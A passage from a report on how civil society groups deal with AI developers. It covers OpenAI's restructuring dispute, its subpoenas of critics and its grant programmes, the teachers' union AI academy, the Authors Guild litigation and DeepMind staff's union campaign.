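A small interview study in Europe, *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about access. The researchers contacted 17 groups that had worked on the EU's AI Act, the AI treaty of the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), or both. Six agreed to an interview of 30 to 45 minutes.

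Several interviewees said that the most useful discussions happened informally, around in-person meetings. This favours large companies with offices in Brussels over groups that can't afford to travel. One interviewee said there was little funding for advocacy before EU institutions, and that official consultations could feel like a "box-ticking exercise". The same person added that many decision-makers were open to real discussion once a group reached them. All six interviewees noticed that opportunities to participate narrowed when the Council of Europe moved from preparatory work to drafting the treaty.

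Groups shared contacts and signed joint letters. Small organisations supplied evidence to larger ones, which had better access to policymakers. This complicates any count of positions, since a small group's argument may appear only under a larger group's name. A letter with 100 signatures may also use wording that two or three organisations chose and the others were content to support.

Ki and colleagues, like Taylor's team in its study of four countries, spoke to groups that had accepted an official invitation. Organisations that refused to take part might have been much more hostile. The interviews also concerned access to governments. Such access can affect how a group lobbies, but it is weak evidence of how the group would treat a company that controlled access to its own models.

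### AI safety as a close-knit community

Groups may take similar positions because their staff belong to the same intellectual community, regardless of who pays them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI form an "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Many of this community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

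Ahmed and colleagues examined four kinds of activity that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They found members throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. A student might join a reading group, get career advice from an organisation in the community and then take a job at a developer, while still reading the same forums as people at policy institutes.

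A score for staff ties based on jobs and shareholdings would miss most of these connections. The connections don't necessarily make groups milder, because the shared beliefs include the view that AI could be extremely dangerous. They could make a group more willing to trust particular people at a developer, or more alarmed by what those people say in private. Researchers would need to study a group's conduct to find out which.

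Overlapping funders are part of this account. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many organisations, researchers and media projects. Ahmed and colleagues say that these grants strengthened the community and spread its ideas. The fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community's influence kept growing. This suggests that the community's shared beliefs did not depend on one donor's money, but the evidence is weak because other donors with similar beliefs were still giving.

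The field's funding has since become more varied. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Advocacy groups may have gained less from this change than technical researchers have, because investors expect a return and governments rarely pay groups to campaign. A group that opposes developers could therefore still depend on a few philanthropists.

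Ahmed's team studied only the AI safety community, so its work can't show whether other groups that criticise AI are less close-knit. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer a partial comparison in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 3,555 research papers, about half on AI safety and half on AI ethics, which has focused more on present harms such as discrimination. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field.

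AI safety and AI ethics papers hardly discussed the other field in 95.4% of cases. Insularity is therefore not peculiar to AI safety, though the figure includes narrow technical papers that had no reason to discuss the other field. Only 32 papers fell into the category that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "radical confrontation", which means attacks on the other research camp, and ethics papers were more likely to do so. These papers can't be used as examples of confrontation with firms, because a paper that criticises AI safety researchers could be friendly or hostile to OpenAI.

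### How self-reports and self-selection distort the results

Respondents often stand to gain from certain answers. A group that hopes for a grant has a reason to say in a survey that it lacks money, even if weak management is a bigger problem. A group with corporate funding has a reason to say that its donor never influences it, and its staff may sincerely believe this. Published work can be guarded too. The journal editors who introduced the issue containing Ahmed's study argued that the wealth and power of a few industrialists limit what can appear in computer science publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

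Because groups choose whether to take part, funded groups can appear milder than unfunded ones even when they are not. In a hypothetical set of 200 groups, half receive money from a developer, and 50 groups in each half confront developers. Unfunded critics are eager to answer a survey about company influence, but funded critics worry that their donor will recognise them, so fewer of them respond.

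| | Groups | Share that answers | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, confrontational | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Funded, mild | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Unfunded, confrontational | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Unfunded, mild | 50 | 20% | 10 |

The survey would find that 33% of funded groups and 75% of unfunded ones were confrontational. Its overall response rate would be 35%, the same as in the interviews by Ki and colleagues. Surveying 2,000 groups would not make the results more representative if the same kinds of group did not respond, so the 293 responses to CIVICUS are not necessarily more representative than the 85 to Globethics.

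Researchers could reduce these problems by asking about specific actions, such as whether a group publicly criticised a named company in the past year, and checking the answers against its website, court records and press coverage. They could check the same records for groups that did not reply, to see whether they differ from those that did. Both checks require knowing which groups responded, but people are more willing to speak freely about their funders when they are anonymous. An independent research team could keep the names confidential, match the answers to grants and public statements, and publish only the combined results.

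## The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, dozens of civil society groups had to decide how to respond to OpenAI's plan to change the legal structure that put a charity in charge of its business. The groups differed widely in funding, size and aims, but because they all faced the same plan, their responses are easier to compare than in cases that involve different firms and issues. OpenAI also subpoenaed some of its critics and gave a grant to at least one, which provides some evidence of whether subpoenas or grants affect what a group says.

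### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, investors' profits were capped, and the operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of profit. In late 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated him. After that, investors were reportedly reluctant to accept the structure, and in 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025.

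OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it with conditions. The business is now a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, keeps almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and owns about 26% of it. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

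One of critics' two main objections was about control. The newsletter Obsolete pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and that legal scholars could find no case of a court enforcing a Delaware public benefit corporation's public purpose. The foundation can replace the directors, but in January 2026 all but one of its own board members also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

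The other objection, made by Aguilar and Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, was that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the charity received a fair price for what it gave up. OpenAI answers that its structure ties the charity's wealth to the company's success, so the foundation can give away more as the company grows.

### Who objected, and how

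The largest group of critics was EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, unions and foundations. In its first letter, in January 2025, it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate and to protect the charity's assets. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025) lists the 27 signatories, about a dozen of whom led organisations that make grants. By April the coalition had about 60 members and had filed a petition that obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

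The coalition's aims were less radical than its tactics might suggest. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the members wanted the assets properly valued and held by an independent body. He said they did not oppose every nonprofit conversion and were not judging AI itself.

California had done this before. When Blue Cross of California and Health Net became for-profit businesses in the 1990s, the state made sure that part of their value went to new health foundations. Two of those foundations, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, signed the 2025 letter.

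A separate group, Not For Private Gain, wrote to both attorneys general in April 2025. It was more concerned with who would control OpenAI than with the price. It listed six legal safeguards under the old structure, such as the priority of the mission over profit. In May it found that OpenAI's revised plan would abolish one of them, the cap on profits, and still threatened the other five.

Three other organisations were prominent in the dispute. The Midas Project, which had one employee, and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. The Midas Project also organised an open letter that more than 10,000 people signed. Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring while advocating for SB 53, California's AI safety law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against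 large-scale risks from AI, is far richer than the Midas Project or Encode. In 2021 it received its largest donation, cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI.

| Group | Size and money | Main aim in the dispute | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyesOnOpenAI | 50 to 60 organisations, some with large endowments | Fair value for the charity, under independent control | Letters and a petition to the attorney general |
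| Not For Private Gain | Says it has no money from OpenAI's competitors | Keep the mission legally ahead of profit | Legal letters to two attorneys general |
| The Midas Project | One employee; income under $75,000 in 2024 | Transparency about the restructuring | Report and open letter |
| Encode | Three full-time staff; donors not fully disclosed, according to OpenAI | Stop the conversion | Brief in Musk's lawsuit |
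| Future of Life Institute | One very large gift; earlier money from Musk | Reduce large-scale risks from AI | Public campaigning |

The Midas Project's report and letter are public criticism, step 3 on the scale of confrontation. No step exactly fits a petition for an official to sue, or a brief in somebody else's lawsuit, but both are closest to step 4, formal opposition, because they are attempts to use the law to stop the firm. By that classification, a coalition that accepted for-profit conversions in principle was more confrontational than a watchdog that published a highly critical report. Den Hond and De Bakker's theory, which links tactics to ideology, would not have predicted this. A simpler explanation is that large foundations can afford lawyers, although Encode had only three staff when it filed its brief.

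The coalition's goals are also hard to classify. Protecting charitable assets is an outward goal because it benefits the public. But if a new independent foundation received tens of billions of dollars to spend on Californian communities, many of the coalition's members could expect to apply for some of it. This doesn't invalidate their legal argument, but it means that OpenAI could satisfy part of their demand with grants. Grants could not satisfy Not For Private Gain's demand for legal control.

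OpenAI seems to have tried both friendly and hostile approaches to the coalition. In a letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025, which Obsolete obtained, OpenAI's lawyers named Musk nearly 20 times and suggested that critics' arguments echoed those of competitors. Meanwhile, OpenAI emailed individual coalition members to offer "a different kind of partnership". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded both messages to the Obsolete journalist and complained about them.

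### The subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which lawyers in an American lawsuit can send to people who are not parties to the case. The fullest report of OpenAI's subpoenas is *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field 2025, The Verge). On 19 August 2025, a man with legal papers knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project. Johnston was travelling, and he later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for his organisation.

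OpenAI asked The Midas Project for every source of its funding, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents and messages about OpenAI's governance and restructuring. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money. The broader request covered confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and private details of people who had signed the open letter.

At least seven nonprofits have disclosed that they received subpoenas:

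- The Midas Project
- Encode
- the Future of Life Institute
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI)

The true number could be higher. A group that the subpoena frightened into silence might also have kept quiet about receiving it.

A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the company's nine requests to Encode, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces. Five concerned links with Musk, his companies or, in some cases, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. One concerned attempts to buy OpenAI, including a February 2025 bid. The other three were much broader, covering all of Encode's funding sources, all its documents about OpenAI's governance, and all its documents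 and communications about SB 53 or the bill's effect on OpenAI.

Kwon said he suspected Encode because it had filed a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and he found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

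This explanation is reasonable for the requests about Musk and possibly for the one about donors, but it doesn't explain the request about SB 53 well. Other requests would have covered documents showing that Musk had funded or directed Encode's work on the bill, so OpenAI did not need everything Encode had written about it. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill still before the legislature. OpenAI also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two earlier California bills, one of which might have barred the conversion. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards, but Field reported that the company had publicly fought it.

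The case for sending a subpoena to The Midas Project was weaker, because the group had not taken part in the lawsuit. Kwon said that it and other groups had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about coordination. But a group can oppose the same plan as Musk for its own reasons, and one of the groups, the San Francisco Foundation, says it told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him.

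One suspected link to Musk turned out to be a coincidence. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which OpenAI took as a possible sign of the connection. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's former name.

Every group that publicly answered the allegation denied it. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Not For Private Gain, which is not known to have been subpoenaed, said that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had received no money from one. Denials by interested parties are weak evidence, but these were specific enough that one leaked bank record or email could have disproved them.

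The subpoenas were costly even for groups that handed over little. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that contesting such a subpoena could cost as much as complying with it. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His organisation ran on less than $75,000 a year, so a single uninsured lawsuit could force it to close.

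OpenAI also faced some internal criticism. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the tactics did not "seem great" and warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said Musk was certainly out to get the company.

The courts never settled whether the suspicion was justified. In August 2025, after seeing how much evidence OpenAI was seeking, a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission to gather some of it. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote in October that the period for collecting evidence had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims,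 according to Fortune (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Grants from OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI opened applications for a $50 million fund for nonprofits on 8 September 2025, less than three weeks after the man with the subpoenas came to Johnston's door. A temporary commission of nonprofit leaders that OpenAI had convened during the restructuring had recommended the fund. This was a large increase in giving. OpenAI's nonprofit made about $7.6 million in grants in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for safety research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

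| Programme | Date of awards | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first wave | December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community organisations |
| People-First AI Fund, second wave | 2026 | $9.5 million | Mainly health organisations, and a journalism institute |
| People-First AI Fund, second year | October 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits |
| Policy projects | August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects |

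The first wave of grants averaged about $195,000 per group. Nearly 3,000 groups applied, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), so roughly one in 14 received one. Outside advisers reviewed the applications, but OpenAI's board made the final decisions, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported.

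The conditions look generous, since recipients can generally spend the money as they like and the OpenAI Foundation promises in *Committing to communities* (2026) that a group's choice of AI provider will not affect funding decisions. The eligibility rules are more restrictive. In 2026 applicants needed an annual budget of $500,000 to $10 million, and the fund excluded university centres and think tanks housed within larger institutions. The Midas Project would have been far too small at its 2024 income, and most of the big foundations in EyesOnOpenAI would have been too large.

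Most of the recipients had nothing to do with AI policy. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh, for instance, received $90,000, about a tenth of its annual budget. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a second year of grants to legal-aid offices, arts organisations and local newsrooms. A grant cannot make a youth orchestra less critical of OpenAI if the orchestra has no record of criticising it. The grants to newsrooms matter more, because newsrooms may have to report on the company.

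The director of PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, signed the coalition's first letter in January 2025, and PICO received $450,000 in the fund's first wave of grants. Since the fund accepted only organisations with budgets under $10 million, the grant was worth more than 4.5% of PICO's annual budget. The director said it came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all charities of its kind. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

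The coalition remained confrontational after the grants. In May 2026 it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI and order an independent valuation, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Later that month it accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing over a contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which several of them had invested, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. By July it had also asked the federal securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure before selling shares to the public.

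The lists of grantees do not show who refused the money, because a critic missing from them may have been ineligible, been rejected, or chosen not to apply. Some of the coalition's leaders scorned the offer. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called the first grants "embarrassingly small", and Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity described the foundation as a "glorified corporate social responsibility program". A bigger programme might satisfy Howard, but Bracy said her description would hold even if the foundation spent $50 billion.

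Money from OpenAI itself has been more contentious. In December 2025 the company offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health while facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. Some critics called this "grantwashing", arguing that small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created, carries less of this risk. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects receive funding, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

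Company money can also create new advocacy groups. Daily AI News, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that OpenAI was the biggest funder, and perhaps the only one, of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for a bill that OpenAI and Common Sense Media supported. The coalition's messages to child-safety groups reportedly didn't mention OpenAI's role, and some groups supported the coalition without knowing about it. Their names on the coalition's list would therefore be poor evidence that they are friendly towards OpenAI.

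### Whether rivals' money explains the hostility

The public evidence for this claim consists mostly of shared interests. Musk and Meta both compete with OpenAI and opposed its restructuring, and Encode supported Musk's side in court. O'Leary's question about shareholdings was also fair, since a major funder of AI safety work had invested in Anthropic. But shared interests are not evidence of payment, and no document made public in the dispute shows that a competitor paid any of these groups to attack OpenAI.

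The Future of Life Institute is the one group here with a known financial tie to Musk. After Buterin's gift, it could have kept operating without Musk's support, so the tie would score 1 on money, not 2. The safety grades it published for AI companies also count against the idea that it was working for him. In July 2025, a month before OpenAI subpoenaed the institute's president, it published grades from an expert panel that gave OpenAI a C and gave both Meta and Musk's company, xAI, a D.

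If Musk's campaign had been driving the critics, as OpenAI's theory holds, their activity should have fallen after he lost in court. But EyesOnOpenAI sent its Cerebras letter about a week after the verdict and was still pressing regulators in July. This is modest evidence against the theory, because Musk's lawyer had reserved the right to appeal and a coalition can keep going out of habit. The coalition did benefit from the lawsuit, since its letter in early May relied on evidence from the trial. A lawsuit by a developer's rival can therefore strengthen a group's case even if the rival gives the group no money.

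The groups' own goals explain most of their behaviour without a hidden donor. Foundations that grew out of earlier conversions wanted California to follow the precedent those conversions set, and safety groups wanted to keep legal limits on the profit motive at a company building powerful AI. However, the groups withheld most of what OpenAI asked for, and several have not named all their donors. They may have good reasons for this privacy, particularly where donors fear retaliation, but it means outsiders cannot entirely rule out funding from a rival.

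### Whether the grants bought quiet

PICO's decision to stay in the coalition is evidence against the simplest version of this claim, that a group that takes a company's money stops criticizing it. But this is one case, and PICO's director was speaking only weeks after the award. PICO could also remain a member and leave public criticism to others. The coalition's May statement quoted only people from TechEquity, LatinoProsperity and Economic Security California. PICO's own statements about OpenAI before and after the grant would be better evidence.

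The fund could have a larger effect on groups that hope for money. About 13 applicants were rejected for every one that succeeded in the first wave, and many of those rejected could apply again in 2026. A community group considering whether to sign a letter against OpenAI might have hesitated while its application was pending. The NAACP branches in *Hall of Mirrors* were in a similar position. Any such effect is hard to measure because no one records when groups decide not to sign.

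There is better evidence of selection. The fund favours medium-sized organisations that provide services, arts or news, so most of its money goes to groups that were unlikely to confront a developer anyway. The foundation may have chosen them for ordinary charitable reasons, since small community groups often struggle to raise money. The grants could still affect public debate if hundreds of organisations come to know OpenAI mainly as a donor. The foundation also appointed Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, to lead its work with civil society, which keeps that relationship close to the company.

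The dispute cannot settle either claim, partly because several things changed at once. Between May and December 2025, OpenAI made a concession on nonprofit control, subpoenaed critics, completed the restructuring and began giving away tens of millions of dollars. A group may have become louder because the subpoenas angered it, or quieter because it thought the concession was good enough. OpenAI was also the only developer involved, so the groups' stance towards it cannot be compared with their stance towards a firm that restructured in the same way without awarding grants or subpoenaing critics.

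OpenAI's 14 policy projects could provide a cleaner test. The company chose them from more than 400 proposals, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026), and their results are due in 2027. OpenAI says in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it wants recipients to challenge its ideas as well as build on them. If OpenAI published the rejected proposals, they would show whether it had passed over the more critical ones. Comparing each funded proposal with the finished report would show whether any criticism had been dropped.

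## Member-serving and public-interest groups compared

Groups with the same kind of goal can treat developers in opposite ways. Among groups that serve their members, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) trains teachers with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Authors Guild is suing two of those companies. Among groups that campaign for the wider public, Common Sense Media has backed a ballot measure with OpenAI, while Stop AI has chained OpenAI's doors shut.

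Comparing groups with similar goals makes it easier to see what else might explain their different stances, such as money, beliefs about AI's dangers, the developer's conduct, or whether the developer can give the group what it wants. But these cases were chosen because they contrast, so they cannot show what share of unions sue developers or of public-interest groups protest.

### The teachers' union

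In July 2025 the AFT and the three companies announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a five-year, $23 million project. OpenAI says the aim is to prepare 400,000 schoolteachers, about one in ten in the United States, to use AI. Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Castanet's *Big Tech is paying millions to train teachers on AI*.

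The union approached the companies, and its president, Randi Weingarten, said nobody else was helping. It also set terms that limit the donors' influence. Teachers design and lead the courses, which include tools from several companies, and the union owns the materials.

The companies' money comes to about $2.40 per year for each of the AFT's nearly 1.9 million members. The union could operate without that money, so its financial tie to each company scores 1. Operating without it would be much harder for the academy, because Microsoft provides 54% of its announced funding and OpenAI 43%. A researcher who studied the academy alone would therefore score both ties 2.

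Critics think the money compromises the union anyway. First Fish's *An Uncomfortable Union* compares the arrangement to a tobacco company funding courses on treating nicotine addiction, and argues that the companies ultimately want to replace teachers.

The AFT has still publicly challenged technology companies, however. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Weingarten called for schools to keep AI tools for pupils out of elementary classrooms and to ban companion chatbots for students under 16. She also wanted a tax on large technology companies to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and federally developed teacher training that is independent of AI developers. This training would be an alternative to the academy that the AFT's donors fund.

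Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the academy's curriculum, but she negotiated the arrangement, so she is not a neutral witness. Most of her criticism was of the industry as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how freely the AFT would criticize Microsoft or OpenAI in particular. She did complain that the companies had been slow to accept the academy's privacy and safety standards because doing so would mean changing their products.

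Microsoft accepted those standards in September. It agreed not to train AI models on data from students or teachers, apart from narrow safety exceptions, and not to track students. It would be liable for breach of contract if it broke the agreement, according to Engadget's *Microsoft strikes deal with national teachers union* (2026). Six days after the announcement, the AFT (2026) asked federal regulators to investigate the AI sector's debts, which it considered a threat to its members' pensions.

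Anthropic followed in November. Its agreement covers less because Claude for Teachers has no tools for students, according to Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026). The union was still negotiating with OpenAI and had no agreement with Google or Meta. The largest of its three donors signed first and the smallest second, so donation size does not predict the order of signing.

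The protections have gaps. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a school district has to opt in. It covers only products designed mainly for education, so it does not protect pupils when they use general-purpose chatbots. The academy can expel a company that commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Mother Jones twice asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what would happen if the company did not comply, and he pointed to the remedies in its contracts with districts, which vary (*A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal*, 2026).

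Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the union's effort but said the Microsoft agreement did too little to keep children safe. Fairplay wants schools to pause all generative AI products for five years, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. One could conclude that the union settled for too little because its members had less at stake than the children did. Weingarten answers that the union got enforceable rules when no government had provided any.

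The agreement also makes the AFT harder to classify. The union exists for its members, and protecting their pensions serves them, but student privacy is a goal that serves people outside the union. So far, the AFT has won more from developers for pupils than for its members' jobs.

### Authors who sue and want to sell licences

The Authors Guild had 17,500 members at the end of 2025. The Guild and 17 fiction writers sued OpenAI in September 2023 and added Microsoft as a defendant that December, according to the Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the companies needed permission to copy books for training. The companies defend the copying as "fair use", which American copyright law allows without permission.

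The Authors Guild's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the guild does not oppose AI as such and calls licensing "the path forward". In October 2024, with its lawsuit under way, the guild partnered with Created by Humans, a start-up through which authors can license their books to AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Douglas Preston, a former president of the guild, is an investor in the start-up. The lawsuit and the partnership support each other, since a ruling that developers need permission would make licences more valuable.

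The guild does not depend on OpenAI for anything that OpenAI could withdraw. Its members pay dues, and its charitable arm had revenue of about $2.6 million in 2024, according to Impala's *The Authors Guild Foundation Inc*. Contributions made up 78% of that revenue, and none of it came from government grants. The breakdown does not identify the contributors, so some of them could have a stake in AI.

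The guild also treats companies differently according to how they respond. In the month it sued OpenAI, it welcomed a new Amazon policy requiring people who sell books through Amazon's self-publishing service to tell the company about any AI-generated content. Amazon had adopted the policy after months of talks with the guild.

The conflict with Anthropic has largely moved from liability to payment. Three other authors brought the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but the guild advised the plaintiffs' lawyers on publishing contracts and helped its members file claims. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 a book for about 500,000 books, or $1.5 billion in all. A judge approved it on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have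 since appealed.

The two sides in the case against OpenAI and Microsoft finished their written arguments in November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and the guild expects a ruling in early 2027. Because the case is still pending, the guild remains at step 4 towards both companies.

### Why conflict and settlement belong together

Groups that bargain often get an offer by fighting. Suppose, for example, that authors sue a developer for $5 billion and each side would spend $50 million on a trial. The authors should accept any offer above what they expect to win minus their costs, and the developer should pay anything up to what it expects to lose plus its own costs.

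| Beliefs about the authors' chance of winning | Least the authors would accept | Most the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides think it is 40% | $1.95 billion | $2.05 billion |
| The authors think it is 50%, the developer 30% | $2.45 billion | $1.55 billion |
| The developer is sure the authors will never sue | Above zero | Nothing |

In the first case, both sides gain by settling for about $2 billion. In the second, both are too confident, so they go to trial unless new evidence or a court ruling brings their estimates closer. In the third, the developer has no financial reason to offer anything, so the authors have to make a lawsuit credible before they can get a deal.

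A group could therefore be at step 4 one year and sign an agreement the next, with the same goals and income. This change would not show up in Dür and Mateo's contrast between lobbying officials and going public. A researcher who scored the group on a single date might be recording only how far a dispute had progressed.

The AFT has bargained without suing. It can offer companies its approval and the cooperation of teachers, or it can support restrictions that would keep their products out of schools. Such restrictions were a real prospect in September, because New York City had announced a one-year moratorium on AI for its younger students a week before the Microsoft agreement, and Los Angeles had announced restrictions for all its students. Weingarten's May speech may have increased the pressure on the companies, although the two cities' decisions could have mattered more.

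A company can also make a deal with a critic without co-opting it. Whether the company gave the group something the group had already demanded is better evidence than the deal itself. In the AFT's case, Microsoft and Anthropic accepted standards they had been slow to sign in May, though OpenAI had not yet accepted them. Comparing the union's first draft with the final text would show how much the union gave up in return.

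### DeepMind staff who oppose their own employer

Google DeepMind workers in London depend for their income on the company they are confronting. Their campaign grew after Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the agreement, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

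In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition alongside another union, Unite. Only existing union members took part, so the figure does not show what most of the staff wanted. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
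- the return of a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

None of these demands is about pay. The right to refuse would benefit the staff themselves, but the other demands are mainly outward. Anyone who assumed that all unions have inward goals would misclassify this campaign.

Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, as tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reported. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a union official said management had ignored the staff, while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*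 that by 1 December organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 employees.

Even if the union wins the vote, it may not be able to bargain over which contracts the company takes. Management argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law partly supports this. A union that wins recognition through the committee has a right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but needs the employer's agreement to negotiate over anything else.

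The staff have reasons to be cautious. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). DeepMind researchers' contracts also barred them from ever disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over military work, published her contract, and the company is now looking to amend the clause.

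But the company also depends on its staff. Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn writes that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Some staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Resource dependence theory can explain their boldness only if it includes the company's need for them as well as their need for wages.

The scores for money, access and staff do not fully measure this. The two unions have members in many industries and do not rely on Google, but their members at DeepMind do. This difference helps the campaign because John Chadfield, an official who works for the Communication Workers Union, could criticise Google under his own name, while the DeepMind employees who spoke to reporters mostly did so anonymously.

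Google's dealings with unions also vary. Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Google agreed in early November to let another union, Prospect, speak to its employees across the UK. Access to staff is a much smaller concession than recognition, and the agreement does not show whether Google prefers Prospect to the two unions that raised the issue of the military contracts.

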